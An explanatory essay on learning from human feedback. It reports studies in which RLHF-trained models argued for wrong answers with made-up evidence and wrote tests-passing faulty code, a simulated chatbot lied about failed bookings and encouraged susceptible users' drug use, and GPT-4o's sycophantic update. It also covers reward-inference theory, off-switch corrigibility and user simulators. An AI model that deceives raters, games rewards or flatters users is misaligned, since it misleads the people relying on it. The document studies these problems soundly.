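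### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the problem with real people. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge whether the outputs were correct, with more pay for correct judgments. The passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, and the readers had three minutes to check each answer. The students had ten minutes per program.

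For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
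|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the tests the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

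Two years later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reexamined the code and reported serious problems. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passages, and the language model received only the beginning of each one. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

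They then repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it ended at about 50%. When they restored the cuts to the passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model, whose instructions had been cut short in roughly a third of cases.

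Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is reasonable for raters, but it doesn't explain why the model writing the answers wasn't given most of the passage. The experiment is still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward can't distinguish right from wrong, though it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training does this.

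### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers. This feedback is free and plentiful, but it carries a risk that feedback from paid raters mostly doesn't. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, whereas a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer.

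Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this risk in simulation. They repeatedly trained Llama 3, a small open model that had already been trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to make a booking for a user, but the tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

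In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use, and some rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A model that can tell users apart gets the highest total rating by giving each group what that group rewards. The researchers had told the chatbot that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on it, but it also targeted them without that description.

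Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after this training. With 2% of users susceptible, they were the same as the original model's. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the conversations about temptation. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

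No real users took part in the study, so it doesn't establish how many people would reward a chatbot for harming them. But its results show that a small minority may be enough, and that an average over all users can hide what happens to that minority.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

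The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI had thought this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users can favor agreeable answers.

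OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests for release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on the same assumption as the training. It measured thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how much they used the model. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do well on all three.

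By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The failure came at least partly from a wrong model of human behavior, because if users had given a thumbs-up only to good answers, training on those ratings would not have rewarded flattery. But OpenAI's explanation involves several changes made at once, and it published no experiment that separates their effects.

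OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

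### How common sycophancy is, and what it does to people

Other companies' models are sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The community isn't always right, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer the newest.

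The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, on average, on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. They did not depend significantly on whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or on whether people thought a human had written it. Making chatbots sound colder or labeling their advice as AI is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

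These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether people later apologized. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right to feel they had done nothing wrong. But the ratings are a direct problem for training on approval. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

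That willingness also means that measuring long-term satisfaction may not fix the problem. A company that measured satisfaction by how often people came back could end up rewarding the same flattery. It might be better to ask people weeks later how they feel about what they did on the chatbot's advice, but someone who never learned that the advice was bad would still approve.

Real ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. When the distortion seemed to have actually happened, ratings were well below average if it affected value judgments or actions, but still above average if it affected beliefs about reality. This may be because people can regret an action, but usually don't know when one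 of their beliefs is false. The ratings covered whole conversations, and there was no way to tell how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### In defense of training on approval

Training on human feedback has made language models far more useful. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, and writing an exact formula for a helpful answer is practically impossible. Lang and colleagues list ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems whose developers used this training or a variant of it. The experiment by Chandna and colleagues also supports its use, because the same kind of training that had seemed to teach deception made the model much more accurate once everyone involved could see the passage.

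Developers could also give raters more information, such as a record of what the restaurant assistant did in the booking system, or have a second AI look for errors. Wen and colleagues list other methods, such as splitting a task into smaller parts, generating tests for a program and having two models debate the answer. They note that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle errors that mislead people, where raters most need help. More information takes longer to read, so developers may have to choose between a few careful ratings and many quick ones.

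Another defense is that a capable model may know what people want even when the reward doesn't express it. About a decade ago, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards because it wouldn't know people valued the cards. Dragan now thinks a language model would know. A model clever enough to take over someone else's reservation would probably also know the user wouldn't approve.

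Dragan replies that this knowledge is "not the optimization target". Training rewards whatever raters approve of, even if the model could have predicted that they would object if they knew more. The knowledge can even make things worse. An assistant that has learned to pursue approval, and knows people would object to it taking other diners' tables, can win more approval by concealing the theft. If it wrongly believed people were happy with this, it would have no reason to hide what it did, so someone would probably notice and correct it.

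Developers could instead ask the model what people would want and use its answer as the reward. Dragan considers this promising but says models' answers are not yet reliable enough. In one example from 2024, a model was asked whether it would make people believe they were happy if making them really happy was very costly. Its answer was no when it had to explain itself, and yes when it had to answer in one word. Newer models may be more consistent.

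The simulated booking task shows a harder problem. Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter unacceptable conversations out of the training data. The model could detect open encouragement of drug use, but it often missed subtler ways of steering users. A model trained on people's approval might also rate flattering answers too highly.

Dragan also recommends that an AI stay uncertain about what people want, instead of settling on a single set of scores. This helps when the ratings leave a question open, such as whether people who like one emoji in an answer would like fifty. But it doesn't help when the ratings are consistently wrong, as they would be if every user who saw a stolen reservation gave it a thumbs-up.

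## How much error in the human model reward inference can tolerate

Suppose someone values a nearby café at 3 points and a better one across town at 5. The far one takes longer to reach, and at the moment of choice the delay reduces its appeal from 5 to 2.15. If the person otherwise follows the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, they choose the near café about 70% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)) ≈ 0.70. A learner that uses the same formula but ignores delay infers that the near café is better by 0.85 points, when the person actually values the far one more by 2 points.

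As in the earlier evening class example, more data only narrows the learner's margin of error without correcting its estimate. After 10,000 visits, the margin of error is about 0.04 points, but the estimate is still off by 2.85 points. Raters who consistently prefer flattering answers cause the same problem in chatbot training.

### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from mistakes

Without further assumptions, a learner cannot tell from the visits alone that delay is distorting the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what happens, and a "planner" p, which turns R into behavior and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner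 would turn that reward function into that behavior.

Someone who regularly goes to the nearer of two cafés might like it best, might prefer the far one but be impatient, or might even dislike the near one and be very bad at getting what they want. All three explanations can predict exactly the same visits. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the learner couldn't tell them apart even if it knew what the person would do in every situation.

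When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose a sensible account of someone has planner p and reward R. A second account says that the person wants the exact opposite, −R, and has a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behavior. The second account's program is barely longer, since it adds only two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their reverse.

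Some absurd accounts of a person's behavior are about as short as any account can be. In one, the person has no goals and just behaves as they do. In another, they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they did at each moment. Written as a program, either account needs little more than a description of the behavior, which every account has to reproduce anyway.

A sensible account must also specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue, but do not prove, that such details make sensible accounts longer than absurd ones. Their proofs about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen account short.

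People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what counts as sensible behavior that people can't get from observation alone. For example, assuming that people don't always act against their own interests would rule out the reversed account. Reward inference is still possible, but its designers have to choose some assumptions that they can't check against the data.

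### Two theorems about small errors

Hong and colleagues make a more favorable assumption, that a learner with a perfect human model would find the one true reward. They then ask what happens when the model is slightly wrong. They write θ* for the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ for the ones the learner infers. The person's real behavior is π*, and the assumed model is π̃.

The error in the model is measured by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real behavior. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person really takes. The divergence is zero when the model is exactly right.

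The discouraging theorem covers tasks where actions vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, and any divergence ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the model by less than ε in every situation, and yet

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest value this squared distance can take)

The proof constructs this person around the recorded data. For example, a learner might see someone choose 1 once on a slider that runs from 0 to 1, and infer that the person likes high settings. But the person likes low settings, apart from an odd attraction to a tiny region around 1. If that region is narrow enough, the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and the inference is about as wrong as it can be.

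Real people are unlikely to cause this failure, because their quirks would have to match the exact actions in the data. Even a person with such quirks would rarely choose a setting inside the narrow region, so the data would be unusual for them too.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called log-concavity:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. If c stays the same, halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

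The condition requires that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bend downward everywhere by at least c. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. The person with the odd attraction breaks the condition, because their behavior changes abruptly at one particular reward.

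Some ordinary tasks break it too. In a small navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges, and a small error in the human model might move the estimate from one to the other.

The café example shows how useful the guarantee is. Suppose the learner knows that the near café is worth 3 and that the two differ by at most 2 points. With plenty of data, the results are as follows.

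| Appeal of the far café after delay | Inferred advantage of the far café | Actual error | Error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2.15 | −0.85 | 2.85 | 12 |

The guarantee is close to the actual error when the bias is mild, but uninformative when the bias is severe, because no error in this example could exceed 4 points anyway.

Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. For short-sightedness, the limit depends on the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a real one of 0.90, the limit is 1,200, while the divergence in the severe café case is only 0.92. The limit does fall to zero as the assumed factor approaches the real one, so the error must disappear too.

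Another limitation is that the theorem compares only rewards, not the behavior of a system that uses them. Hong and colleagues point out that in a new environment, a slight disagreement about rewards can lead to a large difference in results.

### Tests in simulation and with people

Hong and colleagues tested whether realistic biases fit the encouraging theorem or the discouraging one better. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head past deadly lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer reward worth 1. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the person either underestimated this risk or was short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the human model.

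The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game where the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad from how someone flew. The simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or were still learning the game. Ten real people then played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to that network. The inferred location became more accurate as the assumed model did.

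This is good evidence that extreme sensitivity is not typical. But the learner had to infer only one number in each task, and the "real" behavior in the human test came from the imitation network. A person's values have many more dimensions, and there is no known right answer to check the inferred values against.

### When irrational behavior reveals more

A perfectly rational person who prefers the far café goes there every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 50. The visits show which café they prefer but not by how much. Someone who makes random errors mistakenly goes to the near café more often when the difference is small, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates how much they prefer the far one.

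In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that many biases can make a person's rewards easier to infer if the learner models the biases correctly. They simulated people with different biases in 20 small random decision problems. For every kind of bias they tested except one based on loss aversion, the learner inferred rewards better from a biased person than from a fully rational one for at least one strength of the bias.

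In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed. The learner got about half of the information it needed to identify the true reward setting out of four by watching the short-sighted drivers, but almost none by watching the far-sighted ones.

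A learner that treated biased people as noisily rational could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. In many cases, though, knowing the kind of bias was enough for the learner to do much better, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming none.

In the café example, a learner can infer from the visits that the far café's appeal at the moment of choice is 2.15. If the learner assumes that delay leaves 60% of the café's value, when the true share is 43%, it estimates the full value at 2.15/0.6 ≈ 3.6. This is well below the true value of 5, but the learner still correctly ranks the far café first. Any assumed share below about 72% gives the right ranking.

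These results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the bias, so they knew what it was. With real people, someone has to identify the bias first. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study that tried to learn people's biases from their behavior on similar tasks. It concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

### Options the person never had

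A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

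The researchers tested five kinds of mismatch in simulated grid worlds, with 24 trials of each. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a robot earns than one that knows the person's real options.

| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's list of the person's options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | −0.001 |
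| No | Includes extra ones | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mismatches did no harm. But the worst trial in the last row had a regret of 24.7. Regret can be high when a person has only bad options and the robot wrongly assumes they had better ones. In one example, the person can choose between two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes the person could also have taken several shorter, safer routes, so it concludes that they want a long walk through lava when they actually want to avoid it.

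Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of possible options, which makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. A short list can also make the error easier to detect. If a person does something the robot considered impossible, the robot's model must be wrong, and the robot can switch to a safe default.

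### Errors that leave the ranking intact

The average regrets in the first two rows of the table cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that this must happen if the person would choose the same thing from either list and both directions of error are equally likely. The cancellation would not help designers who regularly overestimate what people notice.

Other errors are always harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors a learner can make safely. A wrong β is the simplest case, since it only scales the differences in reward between options. Armstrong and Mindermann note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior is best.

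The wrong β starts to matter when people choose more carefully in some situations than in others. Suppose someone has a β of 2 for careful decisions and 0.5 for hurried ones, and the learner assumes a β of 1 for both. The learner would estimate a 1-point difference in reward as 2 points in a careful decision, and a 3-point difference as 1.5 points in a hurried one. If it had to trade one against the other, it would give up the 3-point difference to keep the 1-point difference.

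### The off switch

A system that has inferred the wrong goal can still be safe if it lets people correct it. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the goal that determines it. In a typical round, the person acts, the robot uses that action to update its estimate of the goal, and then the robot acts.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this to a single decision. The robot can take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

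Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, Δ is never negative. The robot loses nothing by waiting, because the person will switch it off only when that is for the best.

In this example, the person can make mistakes. Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 70% chance of being worth 2 and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average. If the person judges the action correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 0.7 × 2q − 0.3 × 2(1 − q) = 2q − 0.6 on average. The next table gives values of q calculated from the noisy-rationality formula.

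| The robot's estimate of the person's β | Chance that the person judges correctly | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfectly rational) | 100% | 1.40 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.16 | +0.36 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 0 (random) | 50% | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The robot is 70% confident that the action is good, so it should wait only if q is above 70%. Sometimes it is sensible not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

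The more dangerous error is for the robot to underestimate the person, which in this example loses more than twice as much value as overestimating them. If β is really 1 and the robot estimates 0.25, it acts without asking, and 30% of its actions are harmful. If it had waited, the person would have stopped most of these, and only about 4% of its proposals would have led to harm. If β is really 0.25 and the robot estimates 1, it waits when it would do better to act, and the average value falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but the person stays in control.

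A wrong human model can also make the robot so sure of the wrong goal that it has little reason to accept a correction. After thousands of visits, the robot in the café example is almost certain that the near café is better. If it is 99% confident and the stakes are equal either way, it will follow a request to go to the far café only if it considers the person more than 99% reliable. Otherwise it will treat the request as a slip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the extreme case, in which a robot with no doubt about the goal has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person, but they left the effects of a wrong human model to future work.

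Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. In the same paper's calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when the robot has many actions to choose from.

### Assistance games in 2026

Even an accurate estimate of someone's rationality may not be enough if the robot ignores the person's attempts to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person may have a "side" goal, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a "mixed" goal, which needs one at the side and one on top.

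Standard reward inference treats the person as an expert working alone. Under that assumption, someone with the side goal must place a block at the side, while someone with the mixed goal is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the side goal probability b, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b), so a 25% probability rises only to 40%. The robot still considers the mixed goal more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. The mixed structure gets built either way, so a person who wants the side structure can't get it.

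The remedy is for the robot to treat the person's move as a message. A person who expects the robot to react would place a block on top to show that they want the mixed structure, so a block at the side must mean the side goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy in games where sending the message has no downside for the person.

The new robot's model of humans can also be wrong. Suppose the person has the side goal 25% of the time and the mixed goal otherwise, and knows nothing about the code. The standard robot builds the right structure 75% of the time, whenever the person has the mixed goal. The new robot is always right about the side goal but misreads half of the people with the mixed goal, so it succeeds only 62.5% of the time. People who learn the code can get whatever they want from the new robot, while learning doesn't help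 someone who has the side goal and is working with the standard robot. The researchers demonstrated the method by calculation, so it is unknown how quickly real people would learn the code.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person and the assistant have to develop such a code as they play. Other researchers had already trained agents that perform well in assistance games, but this paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in computer science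 is false.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which is a much stronger assumption about human behavior than noisy rationality. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant usually sees only a click or a rating and has to infer the reward from that.

### Learners that stay wrong

A system that acts on its conclusions also influences the data it receives next. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a concept from economics to describe how an error can sustain itself. The learner takes an action a and observes the consequences, whose true probabilities are Q(· | a). It then picks the model Q_θ, from those it can represent, that comes closest to the observations:

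θ*(a) = the θ that minimizes KL(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a))

Suppose a learner takes action a and fits a model to the consequences. If a is also the best action according to that model, the learner has no reason to change. It can keep taking a indefinitely even if another action would be much better, because the model only has to fit the consequences of what the learner does.

Xu and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. A chatbot whose model can't distinguish approval from accuracy will flatter users, receive approval and take it as confirmation. They argue that this behavior can therefore persist even when the size of rewards and penalties changes, and report supporting experiments on six families of language models. Their theory relies on a considerable idealization, that a language model is an agent that picks the best action according to its beliefs.

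An app that recommends cafés could get stuck in the same way. If it asks people where to go only when they are ready to leave, they choose the near café 70% of the time, and its model, which ignores delay, fits their choices perfectly. If it asked a day ahead, when people judge both cafés at their full value, they would choose the far one about 88% of the time. No single difference in value can explain both results, so the designers would know the model was wrong. But the app has no reason to ask early, because timing makes no difference in its model.

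Even then, the two sets of answers would not show which one reflects what people really want. Most people would probably trust the choice made a day ahead, but trusting it requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

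## Testing with simulated users

Finding out how people behave requires studying real people, but recruiting them is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often test AI systems on simulated users, which are now usually language models told to play a customer, patient or student. Developers also use simulated users in training, where an agent may need far more conversations than people could supply. But a simulated user is itself a model of human behavior, and its errors can affect every system that developers test or train with it.

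### How tau-bench works

The benchmark tau-bench tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer and receives a written goal, such as returning an air purifier, along with the details this customer would know. The agent, another language model, is given the company's rules and can use tools to look up and change database records, but it can't see the customer's instructions.

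When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to receive (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). Nobody has to read the conversations, so developers can repeat all 165 tasks after every change to the agent. The score predicts success with real customers only if they behave much like the simulated ones.

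### Putting people in the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study at Carnegie Mellon University, compared people and language models in the role of customers. The researchers had 451 American adults play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people on each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

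To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, they created the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behavior: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react to errors. Each combines several measurements, such as the share of messages with polite words. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, their agreement is

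100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

This score is 100 when the two are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Another score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The last score compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

The next table applies the formula to some average figures for GPT-4o.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o | Agreement |
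|---|---|---|---|
| Had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Included polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Switched to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, which is a realistic maximum. The index can hide large differences between its parts. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for reactions to errors but only 45.1 for communication style. The index also relies on averages, so a simulator could score well even if its simulated customers varied much less than real ones.

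The simulators were generally politer and wordier than people, gave more of the facts early and complained less. When an agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if available, an order number, one person typed only the name and ZIP code and needed eight messages to complete the return. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. When an agent found the wrong flight booking, a person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and asked for help.

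Such customers make the agent's job easier, because it rarely has to work out what is missing or recover from a misunderstanding. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Its success rate was lower with four models trained to imitate people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to realism.

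Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators. OpenAI's newer models generally behaved more like people than its older ones did, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7. A plausible explanation, from *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), is that companies train these models to be helpful and explicit, whereas real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative.

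Asking a simulator to act more like a person didn't fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average error in its success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

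The automatic check often disagrees with people's judgments. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these ratings may be wrong, because a customer can't see the database and might not notice a wrong entry. Still, the tau-bench score wouldn't measure customer satisfaction even with a perfect simulator.

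### Different failures and different speakers

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent in every test and also played the simulated customer. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of the simulated customer's five attempts succeeded, from none to all five.

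Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time. Chance may explain some of these gaps, because five attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. If the simulated customer's true success rate on a task were 30%, it would still fail all five attempts about one time in six.

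The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to determine who was at fault.

| Number of failures caused by | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 22 | 11 |
| The user alone | 18 | 28 |
| The agent and the user together | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

A developer who saw only the simulated failures might focus on the agent's mistakes and neglect its ability to catch the user's. The share of user errors may be too high, though, because participants were following written instructions and could forget a request that a real customer would remember.

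The agent also served some groups of Americans worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

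The simulated success rate averaged 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That figure was almost exactly right for the speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for the speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on it would not learn that its agent served one group worse.

Changing the simulator can also shift scores in a way that looks like a change in the agent. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

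### Expecting people to be rational

Language models also tend to predict that people will act more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles. Many people would take a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12, but someone who maximizes the average payoff would choose the gamble, which is worth $6 on average.

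The researchers compared the predictions with people's real choices on 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff (1 is a perfect match), while people's real choices had a correlation of 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's real choices than its predictions of what people would choose. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier and still inaccurate.

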